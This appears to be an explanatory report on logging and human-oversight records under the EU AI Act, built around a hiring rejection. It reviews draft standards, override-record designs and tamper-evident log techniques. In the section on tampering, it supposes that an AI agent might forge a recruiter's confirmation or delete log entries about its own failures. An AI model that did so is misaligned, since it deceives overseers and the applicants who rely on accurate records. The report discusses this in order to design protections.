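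The draft's examples of how to classify an entry include error events, inference events (when a model produces an output) and a "user override event". An override code would let the investigator pull out every override instead of guessing which "status changed" entries came from a person, but a vendor could follow the draft with a different classification. The draft also accepts entries that people make by hand, including overrides. That is useful if the recruiter corrects a ranking over the phone and enters it later, but such an entry depends on her memory and honesty, and it isn't the automatic recording that Article 12 requires.

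The draft separately defines transfer of control as a change in who controls a system, in which one controller releases a set of control points, such as buttons or switches, and another takes them over. It warns that a transfer does not entail using the controls. Suppose the recruiter handed her queue to a colleague at noon. From a log entry for the transfer, the investigator could learn whom to ask about the letter that went out at 14:30, but not whether the colleague had looked at the application. Because the draft also allows a controller to be a non-human external agent, the investigator should check whether the queue went to a person or to another program.

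Clause 6.1 requires the provider to consider risk when deciding which events the system detects, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events it logs. The clause expressly covers events that controllers cause or observe, so the provider can't exclude overrides on the ground that they happen outside the system. The provider can still leave overrides out if its risk analysis supports that, and logging does add cost and can slow a system down, according to the draft's introduction.

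This method has a weakness when the human reviewer is the main safeguard. A vendor might rate a wrong ranking as low risk because a recruiter checks every rejection, and therefore decide not to log it, which would leave no record of the recruiter's checks. An investigator who finds such reasoning in the technical documentation should ask how the vendor knew that the checks took place.

The draft also requires logging functions to make events traceable to one another only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. Without such a link, a log could contain the woman's ranking and an override from the same minute, and the investigator would not know whether the override concerned her or the next applicant.

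### prEN 18229-1, and where human oversight went

CEN's draft is narrower and follows Article 12 more closely. It makes ISO/IEC 24970 a normative reference, so some or all of that international text counts as part of its requirements. In the contents list from DIN (2026), the German standards institute, the clauses on events match the purposes in Article 12(2), covering hazardous situations, potential substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and support for the deployer's monitoring. A further group covers remote biometric identification and includes a clause on the people involved in review. No heading outside that group mentions human reviewers, so the draft is structured much like the Act. An override could still fall under a general heading, for instance as an event that helps to analyse a hazardous situation.

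The provider must decide how much traceability the system needs based on the hazardous situations it has identified, including whether the harm would be irreversible. The draft also has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. A vendor that began by recording only rankings might add overrides after a run of complaints. The new records would help with later applicants, but the vendor couldn't recover the missing entries for the woman who complained.

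Part 1 of EN 18229 now covers only logging. It previously also covered transparency and human oversight, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue. By March 2026, those two subjects had a separate part 3, listed in ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026). According to the list of standards on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, transparency has since become part 2, and part 3 covers only human oversight.

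The contents list of part 3, also from DIN (2026), lists separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and on bringing the system to a safe state. It also lists clauses on retrospective review and testing for automation bias. For biometric systems, it includes technically preventing unreviewed outputs, reviewer independence, and documentation. None of the headings mentions logging, although a clause on overrides could contain a rule about recording them.

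The split could leave the logging of human acts out of both part 1 and part 3, if the drafters of each assume that the other covers it. The same working group is responsible for both parts, which should make this gap easier to avoid. A vendor that buys only part 1, the logging part, may still miss the requirements in part 3.

### Current status, and what citation would change

None of these drafts has legal force under the AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage. The German project entry for the standard has 2026 in its title but still lists the European version as a final draft, so the title does not prove that the standard has been published.

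prEN 18229-1 is at the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. According to ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), the enquiry opened on 28 May 2026 and voting was due to close on 27 July. CEN's catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. Part 3 is slightly behind, and DIN set 7 October 2026 as the end of its public consultation in Germany.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that can speed up AI standards by letting them skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version. If part 1 skips the vote, an objection that it should expressly require override entries would have to wait for the second edition.

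The Commission does not appear to have cited either logging standard in the EU's Official Journal. The first AI Act standard it cited was EN 18286, on quality management, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the announcement to 19 October 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), providers that apply EN 18286 are presumed to comply with Article 17. That presumption does not cover Article 12.

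If the Commission cites EN 18229-1, a vendor that follows it will have a similar presumption for Article 12, as far as the standard covers that article. Vendors could still comply in some other way, but they would have to show that themselves. Citation would also affect the dispute about implied duties. If the published standard requires override entries, a vendor that omits them loses the presumption on that point. If it doesn't, an authority that believes paragraph 2 requires them will have to argue against a vendor that fully followed the standard. The employer gains no presumption in either case that its recruiter reviewed anything, because Article 12 concerns what the software can record.

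## What a record of review, override or halt must contain

If the vendor decides to log what recruiters do, whether or not Article 12 requires it to, it still has to choose what to put in each entry. "User 4471, status changed, 14:32" may well describe a human act, but an investigator can do very little with it, even if she has a thousand more entries like it. Jeroen Janssen's *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, published in July 2026, offers a test for what is missing.

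### The typing-and-relation criterion

The test applies to yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether a person confirmed this rejection before the letter went out. By Janssen's definition, a record answers such a question if some procedure can derive the right answer from the record in every case the question covers. No procedure can do this when two situations with different answers leave identical records. For example, if one recruiter may change rankings, another may only confirm them, and both click "confirm", the log has the same entry for each, and nobody can tell from it which recruiter had a choice.

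The questions have a common form: did event X, of legal category C, stand in relation R to event Y? In the example, X is the entry by user 4471, C is "human review", Y is the sending of the letter, and R is "earlier, and about the same application". The record has to supply two things:

- **Typing:** something that maps the recorded event to the legal category. Without it, X might be a script updating a field.
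- **Relation:** the connection on which the answer depends, which may be order in time, origin, or authority that was valid at that moment. Without it, the investigator has a review and a letter but can't tell whether they concern the same applicant.

Janssen excludes questions that require an evaluation or statistics over many decisions, and names fairness and non-discrimination as examples. The test therefore does not cover the woman's complaint, though it does cover the employer's reply that a recruiter made the decision. It also mostly excludes effectiveness, which depends on what the right ranking would have been.

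The paper works through the question of whether a human was able to intervene. The answer depends on whether someone had the authority to do so and usable time at the point of decision. A log of executed actions contains neither. Suppose the software ranks 400 applicants at 09:02 and sends rejection letters to the bottom 350 at 14:30, unless a recruiter takes someone off the list. If she receives the list at 09:02, she has almost five and a half hours, or about 56 seconds per applicant on it if she works without a break. If it reaches her only at 14:15, she has less than three seconds for each. The software's own log could be the same in both cases, so the record needs to show when the output reached a person who could act on it.

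The record must also show what authority she had that afternoon. Many systems store only a user's current permissions. If the employer in October gave recruiters the right to remove applicants, an investigator who looks in December may wrongly assume that the recruiter already had it in September. A history showing when each permission was granted and withdrawn would prevent this mistake.

One reason to be cautious about the criterion is that Janssen's demonstration of it is close to true by definition. Janssen defines a bare log as one without legal types, authority or derivation, and then shows that questions about those things can't be answered from it. How many real logs are this bare is an empirical question, and Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if the records in use already contain what it requires. Janssen also accepts typing and relations "in functionally equivalent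 form", so a terse entry may be enough when the vendor's documentation explains the status codes and the employer has kept its old permission tables. The practical reason to put this information in the record itself is that those other sources go missing.

The paper describes an experiment that could settle part of this. Three panels of experts would receive the same cases and questions. The first would get only an action log, the second the log with a graph of what derived from what, and the third a record with both types and relations. The main measure is the share of questions each panel answers correctly. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. The July 2026 version reports no results, so only argument supports the criterion so far.

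Even if it is right, it states only a necessary condition. A record can have every type and relation and still be incomplete, selective or false. For example, an employer could label every automatic confirmation "human review", which would make the record easy to read but false.

### Fields for each act

Published lists of log fields are a reasonable start. *ComplianceAtlas* treats six as mandatory: the AI system's identifier, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier and risk flags. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, under which audit logs of certain critical actions should contain the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome of the decision. Both lists provide for roughly one time and one output per event, but a review has at least two times that matter and an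 override has two outputs.

The fields below are closer to what an investigator would need.

| Act | Field | What is hard to settle without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review | Identity of the reviewer, and whether the account belongs to a person | Whether a script made the confirmation |
| Review | Material shown, and material opened | Whether the recruiter saw the CV or only the ranking |
| Review | Times of display, opening and decision | Whether the review came before the letter |
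| Review | Judgement | Whether she agreed, disagreed or passed the case on |
| Override | Original output | What the software recommended |
| Override | Changed output, and whether it took effect | Whether the change altered anything for the applicant |
| Override | Reason | Whether she corrected a mistake or applied a different policy |
| Override | Authority at that moment | Whether the change was hers to make |
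| Halt | Command, with its sender and scope | Whether a person stopped the system or it crashed |
| Halt | Receipt by the system | Where a delay arose |
| Halt | Confirmed stop | Whether the system stopped at all |
| Halt | Actions completed in between | Whom the system affected after the command |

In the record of a review, the material is the field that developers most easily get wrong. The record should keep a copy of the CV the recruiter saw, because a link may lead to a different version if the applicant later uploads a new one. At a minimum, it should keep a hash of the CV, which is a short code calculated from the content that changes if the content does. An investigator can then check whether a copy obtained elsewhere is the same document. The record should also distinguish what the screen displayed from what the recruiter opened, since a CV behind an unopened tab played no part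 in her decision.

The record of a reviewer's judgement needs more options than "confirm" and "change". A recruiter may decline to decide a case, perhaps because she knows the applicant, and pass it to a colleague. If the software has no entry for this, the record won't distinguish her refusal from a case she forgot or one that timed out.

The entry for authority has to draw on the employer's records, since permission settings alone don't establish that a reviewer had authority. Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight. The article is an opinion piece based on readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations. Its list of better evidence includes a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the triggers for intervention and the escalation route. An override entry could refer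 to a dated document with these details, so that the investigator doesn't have to reconstruct them from memory.

A halt takes time, so its record must show when the user gave the command, when the system received it and when the system stopped. Suppose the software is sending two letters per second when the recruiter notices a mistake and presses "stop" at 16:00:00. The system receives the command at 16:00:03 and sends its last letter at 16:00:10. Twenty people are sent a letter after she presses "stop", six because the command was slow to arrive and fourteen because the software kept sending after receiving it. A log with the single entry "stopped by user, 16:00" would not show the twenty letters or either cause.

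The record of each of these acts must link it to the consequence it was supposed to control. A human check that comes after a payment or message has gone out "records consent too late" (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026). *When Agents Act Unwatched*, the paper that makes this point, examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 of the documents. Only 6 clearly showed where a person or policy could stop the agent, and only 1 clearly showed how someone could challenge the result. The sample was hand-picked for technical detail, and the study covers only what developers published, so their products may have controls that the documents omit. Still, an outsider who relied on such documents would learn much more about what the agent did than about anyone's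 chance to prevent it.

*Traccia* (2026) describes a platform that adds the approval decision, the reviewer's identity and any comments to an automated decision's trace, the step-by-step record of what the software did. A recorded approval doesn't show that the reviewer could have refused, so the paper claims too much when it presents adding these details as putting Article 14's oversight requirement into operation.

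### The interaction-trace schema and the CHAP override record

Two proposals from 2026 go further, in different directions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is about the working relationship between person and system. It argues that serious failures often come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight and not from a single bad output, and that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors miss this. Its schema has six items:

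- transfers of authority;
- the system's declared role compared with its observed role;
- oversight checkpoints;
- repair episodes, in which someone notices and fixes a misunderstanding or mistake;
- grounding signals, which are roughly signs that person and system are working from the same understanding;
- who owned the final decision.

The comparison of the software's stated and observed roles is the most valuable item for the hiring case. The employer's defence is that the software only recommends. If recruiters accepted all 4,000 of its recommendations last year without opening a CV, its observed role was to decide. Establishing that role requires records of many cases.

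Shahid, Suttie and Black's *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) is a draft set of rules for how people and AI agents exchange work and record it in a shared log. Each time a person changes an agent's draft, the software creates an override record containing the reviewer's identity, a hash of the original draft, the exact edits, the resulting text, the reason, any policies that applied and the time. A field called "intent_preserved" records whether the person expressed the same decision in better words or made a different one. In a hiring system, this field would distinguish a recruiter who softens the wording of a rejection from one who invites the applicant to an interview.

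The paper's own example shows that such a label is unreliable. An agent has drafted a reply to a customer whose order arrived damaged. The reviewer makes the tone warmer and adds a sentence saying that she has requested a goodwill credit. The record marks the intent as preserved, and the stated reason mentions only the tone. But requesting a credit looks like a new decision, and an auditor who searched for records with "intent_preserved" set to false would miss it. CHAP does not define what counts as preserved intent, so two companies could use the field differently and both follow the protocol. The problem of false typing can therefore arise here without bad faith.

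The CHAP record is clearly better for proving an override, because an investigator can see what changed and who changed it. The interaction-trace schema is more useful for establishing whether the person was in a position to decide, since it covers authority, checkpoints and ownership. A CHAP override record has one timestamp and no field for what the reviewer opened or how long she spent. CHAP keeps some of the missing context elsewhere in its log, including each participant's role and permissions, requests for review, and cases in which someone abstained or escalated. It also has commands to pause, cancel or roll back work. A rollback adds a corrective entry and leaves the earlier ones in place, so the investigator can still see what the person was trying to undo.

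The ICML paper argues that ordinary system logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 in high-risk work shared between people and AI, while Janssen bases his argument on Article 14. Janssen's position is easier to defend, because Article 12 mentions reviewers only for remote biometric identification. A vendor that wants to prove oversight needs the additional fields under either argument.

Neither proposal has much evidence behind it yet. The ICML paper illustrates its schema with an invented hiring workflow and a real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. CHAP has two working implementations that pass the same technical tests, but those tests only check whether software follows the protocol. It is not yet known whether an investigator would reach better conclusions with CHAP records. Shahid and colleagues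 leave organisations and regulators to decide whether a CHAP record is sufficient under the AI Act, and they acknowledge that the protocol can't prevent a person from approving something without reading it.

### One rejection, recorded twice

The difference is easiest to see in a single case. Take the employer whose letters go out at 14:30 unless a recruiter intervenes. An ordinary system log of the woman's application might look like this:

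| Time | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 09:02:11 | Ranking job complete, 400 records |
| 14:28:40 | User 4471, record 217, opened |
| 14:29:05 | User 4471, record 217, status changed |
| 14:30:00 | Mail job complete, 350 sent |
| 14:41:17 | User 4471, record 217, status changed |

The employer could present this as proof of diligent oversight, because someone opened the application before the letter went out and then returned to it, but an oversight record of the same events reads differently.

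| Time | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 09:02:11 | Software version 3.2 ranks application 217 at place 380 of 400 and recommends rejection. The list reaches the recruiter's queue. Letter due at 14:30:00. |
| 14:28:40 | The recruiter (employee 4471, assigned as reviewer since 1 September) opens the summary of application 217. It shows the ranking and its main factor, "gap in employment". She does not open the CV. |
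| 14:29:05 | She agrees with the rejection. Her permissions at this time let her remove an applicant from the list without approval. |
| 14:30:00 | The mail server sends the rejection letter for application 217. Last human decision on it: 14:29:05. |
| 14:41:17 | She changes the ranking from 380 to 12. Reason: "career break for childcare, not a gap". Effect: none, because the letter has gone. The software refers the case to her manager. |

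The two "status changed" entries reflect opposite decisions. The recruiter first agreed with the software, then overrode it eleven minutes too late.

| Question | From the ordinary log | From the oversight record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did a person decide before the letter went out? | Unclear, since user 4471 could be a script | Yes, at 14:29:05 |
| What did she decide? | Unclear | To reject |
| What had she looked at? | Something in record 217 | The summary, without the CV |
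| Could she have stopped the letter? | Unclear | Yes, until 14:30:00 |
| Did anyone override the ranking? | Unclear | Yes, at 14:41:17, with no effect on the letter |
| Was the first decision a real review? | Unclear | Doubtful: 25 seconds, CV unopened |
| Did the ranking discriminate against her? | No answer | No answer, though the reason given at 14:41:17 is a lead |

The better record helps both sides. The employer can prove its claim that a recruiter with the power to stop the letter agreed to the rejection. The woman can show that the same recruiter changed her mind within minutes and that nobody then withdrew the letter. An employer might prefer the ordinary log because the better record gives the woman this evidence.

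Producing the second record requires linking data from the ranking software, the account system, the personnel files and the mail server. This is harder when several AI agents share the work, for instance when one reads CVs, another ranks applicants and a third writes the letters. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), which proposes a standard structure for records of automated decisions, warns that no single log in such systems captures the complete decision. Unless the agents pass the application's identifier along with the work, an investigator will have to match entries by time, and could confuse applications that were processed at the same time.

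### What one company got from 32 hours of work

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) shows how far one ordinary development team got towards such a record. The paper is a case study of a start-up that makes AI software for training and guiding industrial workers and has about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, so the account comes from inside. None of the company's products counts as high-risk under the AI Act, but management decided to prepare anyway.

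After a workshop in November 2025, two developers spent about 32 person-hours over two working days installing Langfuse, an open-source tool that traces what an application built on a language model does at each step. Most of the first day's difficulty came from running the tool on the company's own servers, and the chief technology officer then allowed only one more day because a customer was waiting for a delivery. Engineers could immediately use the tool to trace errors that customers reported, instead of depending on incomplete descriptions.

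But the traces identified only the customer organisation, not the person overseeing the system. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos compare this with the Article 12 rule on naming the people who verify a result. They note that closing the gap would mean changing how the software authenticates users and writes its logs, and might conflict with data privacy. The rule applies only to remote biometric identification, so the company wasn't in breach of it, but the gap still weakens the traces as evidence. If this were the ranking software, the investigator would learn only that someone at the employer had used it, which nobody disputes.

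The gap arose because developers at the workshop welcomed logging as a way to find faults. For that they need the input, the output and the error, but rarely the name of the person who accepted the output. They treated human oversight as a separate requirement, and the first action planned for it was a document with screenshots and workflow diagrams. Any firm that builds its logs mainly for debugging is likely to have the same gap, though one small company is weak evidence about others. The 32 hours covered only the tracing, and identifying reviewers would have taken additional time.

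### A recorder built to show who was in control

Car regulators addressed a similar question earlier and far more specifically than the AI Act does. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. It requires each car with such a system to have a data storage system for automated driving. This device records who had control and when, which helps determine operational responsibility at the time of an incident, according to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* by the British transport research organisation TRL.

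The regulation, in its version with the 01 series of amendments, lists sixteen kinds of occurrence. Those that matter most for control are these:

- **Activation** of the system.
- **Deactivation**, with one of four causes: the off switch, or the driver overriding by steering, accelerating or braking.
- **Transition demand**, when the car asks the driver to take over, with one of eight causes, such as a system failure, an unbuckled belt or a driver who appears unavailable.
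- **Reduced or suppressed driver input**, when the car weakens or ignores what the driver does.
- **Minimum risk manoeuvre**, when the car brings itself to a stop.

Most of the other entries record emergency manoeuvres, collisions, severe failures and several stages of a lane change. For each entry, the device stores the type of event, its cause, if any, the date, and the time to the second, accurate to within one second either way. The software version must be identifiable. If entries share a timestamp, their order must still be clear.

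These entries meet Janssen's criterion quite well for the question of control. They include the cause, so an investigator doesn't have to guess whether "system off" was a decision or a fault. She can also measure how long the driver had to intervene. If a driver doesn't respond to a transition demand, the car must wait at least ten seconds before beginning its minimum risk manoeuvre, except in a severe failure, when it may begin at once. If the log shows a demand at 12:00:00 and a manoeuvre at 12:00:10, the driver had ten seconds, give or take the error in the timestamps. The entry for suppressed input, like the record of the recruiter's override with no effect, shows that a person tried to intervene and the system didn't carry out the action.

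The label for an unavailable driver also has a definition. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, have been present in the last 30 seconds. The word "reviewed" in a hiring log usually has no such definition, so it can mean anything from a careful reading to a click.

UN Regulation No. 157 sets neither a minimum number of entries nor a retention period for the recorder. According to a footnote, the responsible UN working party was considering a requirement of 2,500 timestamps, which it equated with six months of use. When the storage is full, the device overwrites the oldest entries first, and the manufacturer has to document the capacity. The device must record some lane-change entries only if they fall within 30 seconds before an event such as a collision. These rules appear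 to have changed little since. *UN R157*, from the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises later supplements, and the only relevant change it lists clarifies when the device must record an abandoned lane change. More changes may follow, because the UN has put newer recorder provisions into an annex of its regulation on automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Sweden asked at a meeting whether Regulation No. 157 would be brought into line with them.

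A vendor of ranking software could copy several of these ideas with little effort, especially the fixed list of causes. It could also copy the rule that the lane-keeping system may become active only if the recorder is working. If the recorder fails during a drive, the car must immediately prompt the driver to take over. Applied to hiring, this rule would prevent the software from ranking candidates unless logging was working, so an employer could no longer explain an empty log by saying that someone had forgotten to turn logging on.

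Other parts of the comparison don't transfer. The device doesn't record who was driving, but investigators can usually establish that in other ways. Identifying a reviewer may be harder when an employer has thirty recruiters with access to the same queue. The driver's acts are also physical, so a sensor can measure them, as it does the force of a foot on the brake. Overriding a ranking or stopping a batch of letters leaves a comparably definite trace in software, but reading a CV doesn't.

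## Making later changes to a log detectable

Only the employer keeps the detailed record of the woman's rejection. In an ordinary database, an administrator could change "does not open the CV" to "opens the CV" with a single command, and the investigator might never notice.

### The employer's access, and the agent's

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a paper on logs for AI agents, distinguishes four kinds of tampering: editing an entry, deleting one, reordering entries, and showing different versions of the log to different readers. The paper assumes an intruder who takes over the computer, but an employer can tamper with the log without breaking in because it already has the passwords.

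AI agents add another risk because many can run commands and write to databases. An agent that sends rejection letters from an account with write access to the review log could add a confirmation under the recruiter's number or delete the entry for a failed step. This could result from deliberate deception or from a badly written clean-up routine.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program called PunkGo, which keeps a log that agents have no permission to change. Agents submit the actions they want to take, PunkGo checks each one against their permissions, and only PunkGo writes the log entries. But someone with root access, meaning full control of the computer, can stop PunkGo, edit the stored data and rebuild the log. Zhang explicitly says that the design's guarantees don't cover someone with this access.

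In *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), every request from an agent to its tools passes through a proxy, a program that permits the request, refuses it or refers it to a person, and records the decision. The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent shouldn't be able to act without leaving an entry. Mandato was still under construction when Racioppi described it, and the paper contains a plan for measurements but no results. Even if it works, it can't record what people do outside the system, such as a recruiter's phone call.

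Both designs follow the sensible rule that an agent should have no right to write, change or delete entries about its own conduct or about the people overseeing it. The rule does not restrict the employer's access.

### Articles 12 and 15(5) of the AI Act

Article 12 leaves tamper-evidence to the provider, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it prescribes no cryptographic protection. The text also doesn't require anyone to be able to demonstrate that the log is complete and unaltered, although Racioppi argues that this is what matters under Article 12. Such a requirement would be a good rule.

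Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, looks like a better basis for requiring protected logs. Under this paragraph, a high-risk system must be able to withstand unauthorised third parties who exploit its weaknesses to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it performs. The provider's measures must suit the circumstances and the risks and, where appropriate, include ways to detect and respond to attacks such as training-data poisoning. One could argue that a resilient system needs a protected log, because nobody can reliably detect or investigate an attack if the attacker can rewrite the log.

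This argument works reasonably well for hackers but fails for the employer, because an administrator who edits the company's own log is not an unauthorised third party. The employer's own AI agent probably isn't one either. Editing an old entry also probably does not alter the system's "use, outputs or performance", since the ranking and the letter stay the same. A vendor could also argue that passwords and backups are appropriate measures, although neither makes a log tamper-evident.

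An employer that falsifies entries may well breach its duty under Article 26(6) to keep the logs. But that duty is of little use to an investigator who can't tell whether anyone altered them. For now, logs are tamper-evident only if the vendor chooses to make them so or a customer insists on it.

### Hashes and hash chains

A hash is a short code that changes whenever the content does, so it can reveal changes to a log as well as identify a CV. The widely used SHA-256 function turns data of any length into a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same hash.

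Storing a separate hash beside each entry would achieve little, because whoever edits the entry can replace the hash too. In a hash chain, the software calculates each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || entry i)

Here H is the hash function, i is the entry number, and || means the software joins the two pieces of data end to end. For the first entry, the software uses an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros.

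The table applies this to the hiring entries, using invented hashes shortened to four characters. In the last column, someone has changed the second entry to "CV opened" and recalculated everything after it.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. 09:02:11, software ranks application 217 at place 380 | a60d | a60d |
| 2. 14:28:40, recruiter opens the summary, CV not opened | 7c1e | b052 |
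| 3. 14:29:05, recruiter agrees with the rejection | 39fa | e6d8 |
| 4. 14:30:00, mail server sends the letter | d204 | 1b93 |
| 5. 14:41:17, recruiter changes the ranking to 12 | 85b7 | 4fc1 |

If the administrator changes only the text of entry 2, the investigator recalculates its hash as b052, which doesn't match the 7c1e in the log. If the administrator also replaces that hash, entry 3's hash, 39fa, no longer matches, because the software calculated it from 7c1e. He has to replace every later hash too. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who recorded the last hash, 85b7, before the change can tell that the log was altered.

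An administrator can rebuild a hash chain quickly. In the Python prototype built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, recording an entry with its chain hash took a median of 48 microseconds. At that speed, rebuilding a million entries would take less than a minute. A hash chain kept only on the employer's computers therefore protects against little more than careless tampering.

The last entry is the easiest to change undetected, because no later hash depends on it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by editing a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, one at a time. Each entry in their log stored only the hash of the one before it. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits, all except the one to the final entry.

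### Signatures, and keys that the logger destroys

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Only the holder of the private key can sign, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. If the ranking software signs the latest hash, an intruder without the private key can't rebuild the chain unnoticed. The employer still can, since it holds the private key and can sign the new version. The investigator should get the public key from somewhere other than the log, or an intruder could sign a false log with his own private key and supply the matching public key.

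Stolen keys are a related problem, and cryptographers have worked on it since the 1990s. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee gave the goal its formal definition, called forward integrity: someone who obtains today's key should still find it computationally infeasible to alter yesterday's entries. *EmLog* (2017), a paper on secure logging for small devices, explains that their scheme replaces the key at regular intervals. The scheme that Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published in 1999 replaces it after each entry, and *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) sets out how:

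1. The logger and a trusted outsider share a first key, K₀.
2. The logger uses K₀ to calculate a message authentication code for the first entry. This works like a signature, except that the same secret key creates and checks it.
3. The logger derives the next key, K₁, from K₀ with a one-way function, which nobody can feasibly reverse, and erases K₀.
4. It uses K₁ for the next entry, derives K₂, erases K₁, and so on.

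An administrator who takes over the computer at 14:50 finds only the current key. He can't use it to work out the 14:28:40 key, so he can't produce a valid code for "CV opened". The outsider can derive every key from K₀ and check the whole log, but this is slow for long logs because each key has to be computed from the one before it.

This protection disappears if the employer kept a copy of K₀ when it set up the software. The outsider also has to be honest, because anyone who can check these codes can forge them. Holt's Logcrypt relies less on a private verifier because it lets the public check the log, according to the review of earlier schemes in *VCT* (2026), which proposes a logging scheme for chatbot conversations.

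*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a faster system built on the same principle. Nitro records the requests that programs make to a computer's operating system. It calculates an authentication code for each entry immediately and stores the entry later. Some older systems leave entries in a queue before protecting them, so an attacker who gains root access in the meantime can alter them. Nitro doesn't protect entries made after the attacker has root access.

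Nitro also prevents truncation, the removal of entries from the end of a log. Some earlier systems stored a readable authentication code after each entry. An attacker could delete everything after, say, entry 500 and put back the code from that point, and the shortened log would pass the check. Nitro also stores a code occasionally, but encrypts it.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much log data each system lost under extreme load. Across seven stress tests, QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31% and 98%, mainly because it relied on a standard Linux logging tool that discards entries when it can't keep up. Nitro lost between 0% and 2.2%. Hiring software is unlikely to face such loads, but the result shows that a tamper-evident log can still be incomplete, since QuickLog2's cryptography did not prevent its losses.

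### Merkle trees and proofs about a single entry

Forward integrity depends on the logger having been reliable until something went wrong. In a dispute over hiring, the employer may have had a reason to misreport from the start. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, proposed a design in which nobody trusts the logger at any point, and it must regularly prove to outsiders that it has behaved correctly.

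The design uses a Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash is left, called the root. For four entries with the hashes a, b, c and d, the root is:

H(H(a || b) || H(c || d))

Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the employer gives the investigator the entry and the hashes d and H(a || b). She hashes the entry to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a || b), and compares the outcome with the root she already holds. This method, called an inclusion proof, lets her check the entry without seeing the other three.

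Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log with 1,048,576 entries, which is 2 to the power of 20, needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. Zhang measured 448 bytes for 10,000 entries, which matches the 14 hashes that a tree of that size requires. With a plain chain, the investigator would have to recalculate every hash from the entry to the end. For a log with 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach give 3 kilobytes for the tree and 800 megabytes for the chain. Privacy may matter more to an employer than size, because the employer can prove what happened to one applicant without handing over the files of the other 399.

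A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose the vendor received one root when the log had three entries and another when it had seven. The employer sends the vendor five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The vendor can calculate the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match the roots it holds, the first three entries are the same in both logs.

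Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates with which websites prove their identity to browsers, uses these proofs on a large scale. Outsiders have a strong interest in checking those logs for false entries, but hiring logs have no such audience. Crosby and Wallach insist that a log is not tamper-evident if nobody audits it. They require at least one honest auditor and a way for outsiders to exchange the roots they receive. An employer would have to arrange this deliberately, for instance by sending the root to the vendor or an outside auditor every hour.

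### Timestamps and publication

The employer can use a timestamping authority instead of finding its own auditor. Under the internet standard RFC 3161, the employer sends the authority a hash, not the log itself, and the authority signs the hash together with the time. If it stamps the root at 15:00, the investigator knows that the entries under this root existed by then and can detect any later change to them. EU law gives extra weight to timestamps from providers that meet its requirements for qualified trust services, and Racioppi plans to use such timestamps for Mandato.

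A timestamp can't show that the entries were true, or that nobody changed them between 14:41 and 15:00. With one timestamp a day, the employer has up to a day to alter entries. Because the authority sees only hashes, the employer could also obtain timestamps for two versions of the log, one accurate and one flattering, and later produce whichever suits it.

Publishing the root where everyone sees the same value makes this much harder. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish it on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. Their recorder chains the events of an AI agent, groups them 100 at a time in a Merkle tree, and publishes a 32-byte root that also depends on the previous root. If the operator publishes two roots for the same batch under one identity, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. In their tests, only this configuration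 exposed a second version of the log, because each version was valid on its own.

The full system added little overhead. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Using measured usage and assumed fees, the paper estimates that publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The main workloads were artificial, and the paper didn't test a timestamping authority or any other alternative to the blockchain.

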